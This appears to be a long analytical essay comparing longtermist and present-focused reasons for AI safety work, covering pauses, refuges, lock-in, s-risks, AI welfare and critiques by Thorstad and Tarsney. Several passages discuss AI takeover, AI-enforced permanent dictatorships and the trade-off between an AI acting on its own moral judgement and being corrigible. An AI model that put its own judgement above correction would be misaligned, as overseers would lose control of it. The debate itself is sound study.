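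Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the argument about gradual disempowerment, raised a different objection in the online discussion. He said that existing people care about more than their own lifespans, since they also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. He acknowledged that he had not modelled the wish for humanity to survive and left it for future work. This omission is serious even on a person-affecting view, because people who already exist have that wish. In the table, giving it a weight of only 10% of life expectancy lengthened the wait from eight months to 11 years.

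Superintelligence might also fail to end ageing. Bostrom said he had chosen the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI risk is high. He also said that his fuller models, which discount later years, don't favour an immediate launch in every ordinary case, even if people could live for a billion years. But in the simple model, even if superintelligence had only a 1% chance of ending ageing and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, launching it would be worth up to a 25% risk of extinction. That result comes from multiplying a small probability by a very large number, much as in astronomical-stakes reasoning.

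Someone who thinks that years beyond about 70 add little to a life should also wait much longer. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people underrate long lives because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He agrees that better longevity medicine without superintelligence would justify more delay, perhaps 50 years if a breakthrough were clearly coming. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Others pointed out that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

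Several readers doubted that anyone should base public policy on this standard. One noted that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries and would surely regard worldwide infertility as a disaster, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, so concern for existing people describes their behaviour better than concern for everyone who might ever live. Both points are fair, because governments do have some concern for humanity's survival, but far less than strong longtermism demands.

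Officials' usual methods would not support Bostrom's now-or-never threshold of 97% either. If they discounted years of life at the federal rate of 7%, the threshold would fall to about 26%. Officials could also wait instead of choosing between now and never, and many would have to answer to voters who had not agreed to take the risk.

Bostrom describes his standard as only one part of a more complex morality and says that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom promote reckless policies without taking responsibility for them. At least one critic found that the paper often states its conclusions without the condition that only existing people count, and the surgery comparison does read that way.

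### Which delays both views accept

A pause can fail in ways that matter on either view. Bostrom warns that an early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. Regulation might add paperwork without reducing danger. Developers might move to less cooperative countries, or governments might exempt military projects, which face less public scrutiny. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or require a global enforcement system powerful enough to become tyrannical.

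Some of these warnings are about pauses that fail to stop development, which is a reason to design pauses better rather than to avoid them. But someone who cares about the far future has special reason to fear a permanent ban on superintelligence. If humanity could not settle space without superintelligence, the ban would itself be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense.

| Proposal | Counting only people alive now | Counting the whole future |
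|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses its lead for safety work before deployment | Yes, for months or a few years | Yes, but probably too short |
| The US and China briefly suspend large training runs, with inspections | Yes, near the dangerous stage | Yes, as a minimum |
| Deployment waits until a system passes safety tests | Yes, if the standard allows some risk | Yes, with a much stricter standard |
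| Developers stop well before AGI is possible | Usually no | Yes, if safety research continues |
| Countries agree to a moratorium lasting decades | Rarely | Yes, if it reduces risk and can end |
| Countries ban superintelligence permanently | Only if the risk is extreme and stays that way | Probably not |

The first three proposals suit both views because they come late, when extra time is likely to improve safety the most, and because each can end. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and stops when a competitor catches up. But leads are currently only a few months long, which limits the value of such a pause. A short agreement between the leading countries could extend the pause.

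The two views differ most clearly over a long moratorium. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds it soon. If the risk is that high, even someone who counts only existing people might wait for decades or refuse to launch at all, so the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about how large the risk is.

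It is harder to say whether the freeze that four nonprofits asked a California court to impose in November 2026 fits Bostrom's advice. If AGI is still many years away, the freeze would come too early. If developers are close to AGI, it could be the late pause he recommends. It would fit better if it covered every leading developer, allowed safety research to continue and had a clear way to end.

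## Which work needs the far future to justify it?

People who disagree about when to build superintelligence still want many of the same things from it. Other projects produce what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for the present generation. Their main example is a refuge, a well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a global catastrophe and rebuild civilisation.

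The table compares refuges with five other kinds of work that longtermists favour. The shares in the third column are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them.

| Work | How it would help | Share of its value in the far future | Reason that survives without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuges | A few survivors rebuild civilisation | Nearly all | Shelter for the occupants |
| Rules for space | Nobody gains lasting dominance by arriving first | Nearly all for other stars, much less for Earth's orbit | Balance of power between countries |
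| Preventing permanent lock-in | Later generations can still change course | Most | Freedom from a dictator now |
| Wiser use of AI on moral questions | Better decisions about permanent choices | Most | Honest, useful advice |
| Preventing vast suffering | AI systems neither create it nor threaten it | Nearly all | Fewer fights between AI agents |
| Planning for digital minds | Good rules exist before trillions of minds do | Nearly all | Possible claims of today's AI systems |

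### Refuges

A refuge is an expensive way to save its occupants. Suppose one costs $1 billion and protects 1,000 people. Even if a catastrophe were certain and the refuge were sure to work, each life saved would cost $1 million, 200 times the price at GiveWell's charities. Under the American test, the 1,000 lives are worth $14.2 billion, so the refuge would pass only if it were at least 7% likely to save them. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a global catastrophe at 1.85% over ten years, and a refuge would help in only some of those cases. But for a donor who counts 10^16 future lives, the money is well spent if the refuge raises humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 50 billion.

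Beckstead (2015) concludes in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that refuges would probably help less than their advocates hope. A refuge matters only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then rebuild in a way other survivors cannot. Refuges fail the second condition in the case of runaway AI, because a hostile system that had defeated everyone else could easily destroy a bunker.

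In most other disasters, many people would survive elsewhere. Switzerland had more shelter places than residents, American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days with over 100 people aboard, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live apart from the rest of the world. Beckstead found only two proposed disasters that might plausibly leave a refuge's occupants as the sole survivors. One was a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. The other, which he thought highly unlikely, was a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. Refuges might do more good after a famine or social collapse, by keeping together a group with food and useful skills. Even then, he guessed that ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security and research on emergency food would achieve more. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* is more favourable to refuges,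 but its argument starts from the lives of "countless future generations".

Some kinds of refuge do serve people alive now. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* proposes inflatable shelters against mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. A $10,000 shelter that held four people would cost $2,500 a person, and would need only a 1 in 5,700 chance of saving each of them to pass the American test. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* treats whole jurisdictions, such as China and Western Australia during Covid-19, as refuges, and closing a border to protect millions of residents is ordinary public health policy.

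Shulman and Thornley propose justifying refuges that fail the ordinary test by counting what citizens would pay for them out of moral conviction. The US Department of Justice set some precedent for this when it analysed a rule on access for disabled people. It considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay for the rule, and noted that pennies each would be enough to justify the cost. If 330 million Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar goods.

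Future generations will not pay for today's refuges. This weakens the objection that people who care about benefits to strangers also care about costs to strangers, so the two should cancel out. The objection may hold when the beneficiaries also pay.

A bigger problem is that nobody has shown Americans would pay the $5. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Attitudes can evidently change, but the respondents didn't have to pay anything.

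Under the proposal, the budget also depends on how many citizens accept the longtermist argument, whether or not it is correct. That suits a democracy, but a strong longtermist might want to spend much more. Shulman and Thornley, however, expect the first refuges to provide most of the benefit.

### Surviving and flourishing

The other five kinds of work try to improve the future rather than make sure there is one. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series written mainly by MacAskill, argues that such work deserves far more attention. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

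Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* illustrates the argument with two numbers. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar catastrophes this century, and that the future would then be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points of survival, each worth a tenth of the best future, for a gain of 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add the missing 90% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, for a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as much. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future given survival, the ratio between the two gains is

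S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F).

With 95% survival and a future only 5% as good as it could be, the ratio is 361.

MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to influence than survival, which he considers the strongest argument against his view. He places the two "in the same ballpark" and does not conclude that flourishing should receive 36 times as much money. He aims for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future, and he does not specify what that future would be.

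The ratio of 36 depends almost entirely on the far future. MacAskill suggests that even a common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want, might fall radically short of the best future. Most people alive today would gladly accept such a utopia. If someone counts only these people's lives, and expects survivors to live 80% as well as they could, then S and F are both 0.8 and the ratio falls to 1. MacAskill acknowledges that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival.

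### Rules for space

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives two reasons to govern space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured enough of it could outgrow every rival without a war. And almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so if whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few early decisions could determine who owns them.

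Proposals include treaties that require international approval for large claims in space, and limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests seeking a shared understanding that the Outer Space Treaty already makes large claims illegal.

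Rules for other stars mostly concern people who will live long after the next few generations, because light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Rules for launches and orbits matter sooner. In a discussion published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the US could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. An official who looks only thirty years ahead has good reason to study that question, but hardly any reason to negotiate over distant stars.

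### Short dictatorships and permanent ones

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could use AI to search vast amounts of data for dissenters. It also warns that the dictator's AI supporters, unlike human ones, might stay loyal forever. That could lead to value lock-in, in which one set of values gains power and nobody later replaces it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a world government, or a state with no serious rival, might achieve this. The government would write a constitution and train an advanced AI to enforce it. It would give that AI authority over robotic soldiers and police, and store copies of it in several places so no single attack could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. Its leaders might also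 live indefinitely, or design citizens who would never want to rebel.

Even a regime that starts out temporary could become permanent. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. For example, a government that could hold power for ten years might use that time to develop technology that keeps it in power for fifty.

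How much harm permanence adds to a regime depends on how far ahead we count. For people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, a regime that lasts a million years is about twice as bad as one that lasts 20, measured by the years people spend under each. Over the next century it is five times as bad, and over the whole million years it is 50,000 times as bad.

Now suppose one programme lowers the chance of the short regime by one percentage point, while another lowers the chance of the long one by a hundredth of a point. Someone who counts only the next century should choose the first programme, but over the full million years the second does 500 times as much good.

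The same measures often reduce both dangers. *Here Are The Pathways* lists audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems, regulation against surveillance and better security for model training, all of which would also help against an ordinary coup. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless lawmakers renew them. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, operated under interim agreements for about its first nine years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join, so such terms can be useful immediately.

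Other proposals have a weaker present-day case. Forethought worries that people may one day be able to make their own beliefs unchangeable. A rule against adults doing this would mostly protect moral progress in later generations, although a rule against making a child's beliefs unchangeable would protect that child.

### Better advice on moral questions

People may soon rely on AI advisers for decisions that are hard to reverse. Forethought wants these advisers to challenge a user's narrow self-interest where appropriate, as a good human adviser would. It also suggests an independent agency that rates models on how well they help people form correct beliefs and make good decisions. People who already use AI for advice would benefit from both.

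*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests preparing AI systems for much stranger questions. Developers could train them on difficult philosophy, and teach them to recognise when a question has little data behind it and defer to people. One such topic is acausal cooperation, in which agents that cannot communicate still cooperate because each expects the other to reason similarly.

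This kind of cooperation may require an AI to avoid learning certain things. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to share their losses before either knows who will lose money. Both benefit from the insurance. If Alice finds out before they agree, she will accept the deal only if she is going to lose, so Bob should refuse it. A civilisation guided by AI could ruin similar bargains with distant agents by learning too much too early, but this would affect hardly anyone alive today.

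Training an AI to act on its own moral judgement could also make it harder to control. Forethought acknowledges a potentially major trade-off between giving an AI good values and making it corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from people. One benefit of good values is that they might improve a future in which AI has already taken over. Someone who ignores the far future gives this benefit less weight, so they have more reason to choose corrigibility.

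### Suffering on a vast scale

Some longtermists worry more about a terrible future than an empty one. They call risks of astronomical amounts of suffering "s-risks". For instance, an AI that took over might run simulations in which it tortured its enemies, or AI systems in conflict might threaten to do such things to get their way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has worked for years on ways other than alignment to reduce suffering caused by AI. One idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it treats as important, so that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead of people. Another is to give AI systems preferences that are easy to satisfy, so they have less reason to fight. Businesses that use AI agents to bargain with each other would also want those agents to resist extortion, but that commercial need would justify only a small part of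 this research.

Many people who see no loss when a happy person never exists still think it wrong to create a miserable one, so they can support work to prevent vast suffering while rejecting the usual argument against extinction. They still have to count beings who do not exist yet, and whether the work is a top priority depends on how many there might be. A donor who cares about suffering but leaves out the far future would probably do better to fund campaigns to free hens from cages.

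MacAskill estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. He still suspects that making good futures better is the higher priority, partly because he expects missed chances to create good lives to be more common than the creation of bad ones. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and says this has led many people in the field to consider themselves "clueless".

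### AI welfare now and trillions of minds later

If an AI system that exists today can suffer, it has a moral claim today, whether or not trillions of similar minds follow. A person's claim not to be tortured likewise doesn't depend on the size of the population. Nobody knows whether any current system can suffer, so this mainly supports modest precautions. Forethought mentions switching off a system that asks for it, sparing systems from suffering, and hiring people at AI companies to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has done.

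A strict person-affecting view gives this work only limited support. Developers replace their models often, so most of the systems that a new policy would protect do not exist yet, like the unhatched hens in Duffy's study. A rights-based view handles this more easily, because a company can owe decent treatment to whichever systems it is running.

Even for current systems, the number of copies affects how highly the work ranks. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and improves the treatment of a million copies of a model that run all year. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the copies can suffer, the precaution improves an expected 1,000 years of experience, at $1,000 each. GiveWell's charities add a year of human life for about $70, so the precaution would match them only if the chance were about 1 in 70 and the improvement were worth as much as a year of human life. Counting copies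 as separate individuals is also disputable.

The case for planning for trillions of digital minds depends much more on how many there will be. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital minds can copy themselves quickly and live where humans cannot. Early laws could set lasting precedents for how people treat them. Companies that profit from owning AI systems may resist later changes, and may train the systems not to ask for rights. Forethought therefore wants an early debate about whether AI systems should be able to own property, earn money or vote.

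People alive now have their own interests in that debate. Paying AI systems and treating them well might give them less reason to seize power. Legal rights could also help businesses, for example by letting AI agents make contracts. But if every copy had a vote, digital minds would quickly outvote humans, and giving AI systems too many rights too early could make people more likely to lose control. Someone who counts only humans alive today may therefore favour fewer political rights for AI than someone who expects most future beings to be digital.

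### Why longtermists talk less about extinction

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) notes that many longtermists have turned from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. Alignment looks more promising than some of them expected. AI has advanced gradually enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. Hutchinson also thinks the US government respects the separation of powers less than it used to.

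The shift may also have social causes. Many people who do not care about the distant future worry about concentrated power, so it is an easier cause to unite around. Hutchinson remains unsure how far to follow the shift, because extinction is clearly permanent, while the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that lasting changes would have predictably good effects.

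MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that AI safety is mostly about who guides the future, since an AI that took over would probably go on to settle space. He thinks there is less than a 1% chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, but more than a 50% chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. If AI did disempower humanity, he thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that humans would survive beyond 2100, because keeping some people alive would take a tiny fraction of the AI's resources.

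That does not mean most people would live. Another participant in the discussion thought a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. Which of these happens matters far more to people alive today than who eventually settles space.

MacAskill also surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. Out of nine causes, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first and misaligned AI second. AI wellbeing and rights came seventh, acausal trade eighth and space governance last. The sample is too small to represent longtermists in general, but even this group's top two causes are dangers that also threaten people alive now.

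### If someone else would settle space

Extinction might also reduce the value of the far future less than the usual argument assumes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Taking both chances as one half leaves a 25% chance that it stays empty. If the replacements would do as well as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than the usual argument implies.

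On a broader hypothesis, little would be lost if humanity never settled space, because other civilisations would use most of the same resources about as well. This hypothesis changes which AI safety work looks best to a longtermist. Suppose that settling space is worth 1 if aligned AI guides it and 0 if misaligned AI does, and that the two are equally likely. Settling space is then worth 0.5 on average. If other civilisations would recover three-quarters of that value, never settling it is worth 0.375.

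| Change | Value if nobody else settles space | Value if others recover three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Aligned AI settles space instead of misaligned AI | 1 | 1 |
| Misaligned AI takes over but never leaves Earth | 0 | 0.375 |

Alignment work keeps its full value, while work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics loses three-quarters of its value. Keeping a misaligned AI that has taken over from spreading into space goes from being worth nothing to being worth three times as much as preventing extinction. Work on controlling early, weaker AI systems could also lose value, because a system that killed everyone but couldn't survive on its own would leave space to others.

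These figures depend on guesses about civilisations that nobody has detected, and on the assumption that those civilisations would be roughly as good as ours. The figures don't affect the case for protecting people alive now. A pandemic that killed everyone would take 8 billion lives whether or not aliens exist, and confining a victorious AI to Earth would not save anyone living here.

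## How secure is the argument from the size of the future?

Refuges, rules for distant stars and similar projects are worth funding only if the future is likely to be vast and people today can predictably improve it. Critics doubt both claims. One surprising objection is that a high risk of extinction, which longtermists often give as a reason to act, can make preventing extinction less valuable.

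### What lasting risk does to the future

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected number of future centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

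This is close to 1/r when r is small. At a risk of 20%, which is near Ord's overall estimate of one in six for this century, humanity can expect only four more centuries.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus the expected later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

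f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing all of it is worth only one century, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before.

Faster growth in value does not help the argument much if the risk stays at 20% per century. If the value of a century rises with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth about half as much as the present century.

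The value becomes astronomical if risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The table applies it to the worked example's $1 billion programme, which must save 200,000 lives to match malaria charities. Every row assumes 8 billion people alive now and 10 billion births a century, and every row except the second assumes a 20% risk this century.

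| What happens to the risk | Expected lives at stake | Break-even cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% a century | 58 billion | 1 in 290,000 |
| Is 1% now and stays there | 1 trillion | 1 in 5 million |
| Falls to 1 in a million after this century | 10^16 | 1 in 50 billion |
| Falls to 1 in a million after 50 centuries | 240 billion | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1% chance that it falls after this century, otherwise stays at 20% | 10^14 | 1 in 500 million |
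| 1 in 100,000 chance that it falls after this century, otherwise stays at 20% | 160 billion | 1 in 800,000 |

The figure of 10^16 lives therefore holds only if the risk soon falls to about one in a million per century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. It makes sense for someone who faces this danger only for a weekend to spend heavily on surviving it, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

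### Will the danger pass?

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that familiar kinds of progress are too weak to reduce risk by the necessary factor. For instance, if the largest countries acted for everyone on Earth, they would care about at most twenty times as many people as they do now. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Settlement may not protect against a hostile AI, because one that had conquered Earth could probably reach Mars too.

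A better argument is that richer societies buy more safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that technological progress brings protective technologies sooner. Thorstad objects that protective technologies can be dangerous too. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. A participant in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are.

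Thorstad's paper leaves out the argument that matters most for AI safety, that advanced AI would itself end the time of perils. Aligned systems might detect new pathogens early, stop misaligned systems and enforce arms treaties. They might also lock in the same policies for millions of years. On this view, solving alignment would get humanity through the time of perils, while preventing a nuclear war would still leave it exposed to later dangers.

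But lasting safety of this kind seems to need a power that nobody can overthrow, which is also what would make an AI dictatorship permanent. If rival powers survived, AI might invent new weapons faster than new defences. Occasional lapses would also matter, because if one century in a thousand still carried a 20% risk, humanity could expect to last about 5,000 centuries instead of a million.

Longtermists reply that they do not need to be confident. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that risk ever falls to nearly zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. The table supports this reply, because a 1% chance that risk will fall soon still leaves 10^14 lives at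 stake. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, however, the benefit is only about 20 times what a donor would calculate by counting only people alive now.

People also disagree about how likely a fall in extinction risk is before they consider specific technologies. In the discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant argues that this risk must have been low for most of human history, so a high risk now is already unusual, and a return to low risk would be no stranger than permanently high risk. Another replies that risk might keep rising or swing up and down. It seems hard to justify putting the probability of a fall as low as 1 in 100,000 on these grounds, but longtermists still need a reason to expect safety to last.

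The objection most weakens the case for work whose benefits would come late, such as rules for other stars or for trillions of digital minds, because humanity must survive every danger before then. It also weakens the case for refuges, whose survivors would face the same dangers again.

### How influence fades

Even if humanity survives, the effects of a particular project may not last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, while work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

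Tarsney deliberately chooses a low figure for that increase. He assumes that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14.

Later events can cancel the benefit. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the project saved, or a new intelligent species might have replaced humanity anyway. If such events happen at a yearly rate q, the chance that the project still makes a difference after t years is e^(−qt), and the difference lasts 1/q years on average. If civilisation stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the expected benefit is about

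2 × 10^-14 × 6 × 10^9 × 1/q = 0.00012/q.

This exceeds 10,000 only if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 80 million years. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and one event every 7,400 years is rare enough.

The Earth-bound result depends heavily on Tarsney's low starting figure. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies that each $1 million cuts risk by 1 in 100 million. If all of that gain lasted through the first thousand years, the project would beat public health even with a cancelling event every 170 years.

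Tarsney thinks the effects of reforming institutions and values probably fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or might have adopted it anyway. This weakens the case for early treaties on space and early laws on AI rights. Longtermists reply that advanced AI could enforce some early choices indefinitely, but then the case for such treaties depends on that being possible.

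### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Tarsney's conclusion becomes more favourable to longtermism once he allows for uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events come at most once in a million years. The risk project then does at least 47 times as much good as public health. If there is also a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that settlers use whole stars to power happy simulated minds, it does more than 100 billion times as much good.

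However, that advantage may depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10^-18 or less. Someone more hopeful about space settlement and about what $1 million can achieve might put the probability at 10^-8 or more. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what to do.

The argument against fanaticism is that it would let anyone who can describe a large enough prize control our choices. Nobody has evidence that distinguishes a probability of 10^-18 from one of 10^-24, yet the expected benefit of pursuing the same prize is a million times larger at the first probability than at the second.

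Refusing such gambles also has strange results. Suppose you can save one life for certain, or take a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand. Most people would take the chance. If you repeat the trade, each time multiplying the lives by a thousand and the probability by 0.999, the chance of saving anyone falls to one in a trillion after about 28,000 trades. Someone who prefers the certain life to that final gamble must reject one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements makes the last option better than the first.

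Tarsney proposes a compromise that sometimes permits people to ignore small probabilities, depending on how uncertain they are about the value of everything else in the world. He thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough that they should still put existential risk first, but he considers the case borderline.

Refusing ever to act on small chances would also count against protecting people alive now. A $1 million gift that protected them only as well as malaria charities do would have a 1 in 40 million chance of preventing extinction. Many people vote even though their chance of deciding the election is no better. Donors can also judge their gifts as part of a larger effort. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, if returns did not diminish.

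This defence works best for alignment because, by many estimates, the danger is fairly likely. It is much weaker for acausal cooperation, which is useful only if distant agents exist, reason in the right way and respond to what we do. It is similarly weak for expensive measures against risks that are already tiny.

### Would humanity recover from a smaller disaster?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99%. The argument assumes that the survivors would eventually rebuild the population. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test that assumption against three economic models:

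- **Social norms determine family size.** If half of humanity dies, the survivors have the same number of children per family as before, so the population stays half as large as it would have been.
- **Parents weigh children against income.** Scarce workers earn higher wages, so they can afford more children but lose more income by taking time to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculation, disasters that kill more than about 13% of people shrink the later population by an even larger share.
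- **Natural resources limit the population.** Survivors have more land and energy each, so they have larger families until the population recovers.

Only the resource model clearly supports Parfit's assumption. In the model based on income, a nuclear war that destroyed half the people and half the factories would leave wages unchanged, and the population would stay half as large. The war would then halve the number of future lives as well as present ones, so preventing it could be as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

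Alexandrie and Eden also calculate that distributing bed nets, and adding $40,000 of capital for each person saved, would create about a thousand times as many future lives per dollar as biosecurity. They warn against taking this figure literally, since it assumes that the model of today's family decisions will hold indefinitely. The calculation also uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^24 future lives, which depends on humanity, or digital minds, spreading into space. If the supply of stars and energy limits that population, an extra family today may add nothing to its eventual size. Alexandrie and Eden accept that AI could bring resource limits back, because machine labour could multiply until energy or land runs short.

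Their comparison also assumes that governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar would do people alive now the same amount of good whichever risk it was spent on. The small budget for AI safety suggests that they don't. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum post about the published chapter, adds that one project often reduces both mild and severe disasters, which makes it harder to say that either kind deserves priority.

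The finding weakens the case for refuges most. If 1,000 survivors and their descendants had only enough children to replace themselves, each later century would have about one ten-millionth as many people as the usual calculation assumes. That forecast is very pessimistic, since survivors with plenty of land might choose to have large families. But if recovery is doubtful, longtermists have more reason to prevent disasters that kill a tenth or a third of humanity, which people who care only about the present also want to prevent.

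### Helping or harming the far future

Someone who accepts all the large numbers may still not know whether a project makes the future better or worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Tarsney notes that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and that he knows of no collection of forecasts that could be used to judge accuracy over more than a century.

Suppose a project might raise humanity's chance of survival by 2 in a billion or lower it by 1 in a billion, and the evidence does not show which is more likely. If 10^16 lives are at stake, the project might save 20 million lives in expectation or lose 10 million. A larger future multiplies both numbers equally, so knowing its size doesn't help us decide whether to go ahead.

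A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out, since any action is as likely to cause a distant benefit as a distant harm. This is reasonable for accidents, such as a traffic delay that changes which children people conceive. It doesn't help when there are specific reasons to expect both benefit and harm. Safety research, for example, may prevent a disaster but may also speed up AI.

Longtermists can also point out that malaria nets have unknown effects on distant generations. That is a fair reply to anyone who counts those generations but supports only projects with visible short-term benefits. Someone who doesn't count them can consistently ignore the unknown long-term effects of both malaria nets and longtermist projects.

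The long-term benefit of preventing extinction is easier to establish, because it clearly allows more people to live, although the argument still assumes that their lives would be good overall. It is harder to tell whether we should train AI systems to act on their own moral judgement, or give them votes, since either might protect digital minds or cause people to lose control. With so little evidence, it makes more sense to fund research and keep the decision reversible than to campaign for or against these proposals.

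## What does the sorting imply for building coalitions?

An advocate who begins with the size of the future asks people to accept a disputed argument before they hear about any danger to themselves. Most AI safety work can be justified without that argument, so advocates could leave it out and seek allies who care only about people alive now. Two writers in the effective altruism movement recommended something like this in 2022. Critics questioned whether the approach was honest and whether such an alliance would last.

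### Starting with the danger to people alive now

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander (2022) complained that discussions of AI risk often began by asking whether people valued their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He preferred to tell anyone under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they know. Listeners would then argue about whether the danger is real, a question he thought mattered more than whether we can predict our effects on the distant future.

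Alexander also thought that the two kinds of reasoning rarely lead to different decisions. He calculated that lowering the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million is worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. He expected $30 million spent on existential risk to do much better. To match GiveWell's charities by his calculation, $1 billion would have to lower the chance of an apocalypse by about 1 in 30,000. Donors' estimates of what $1 billion achieves range from 1 in 770,000 to 1 in 1,000, so he may be right, but that is far from certain.

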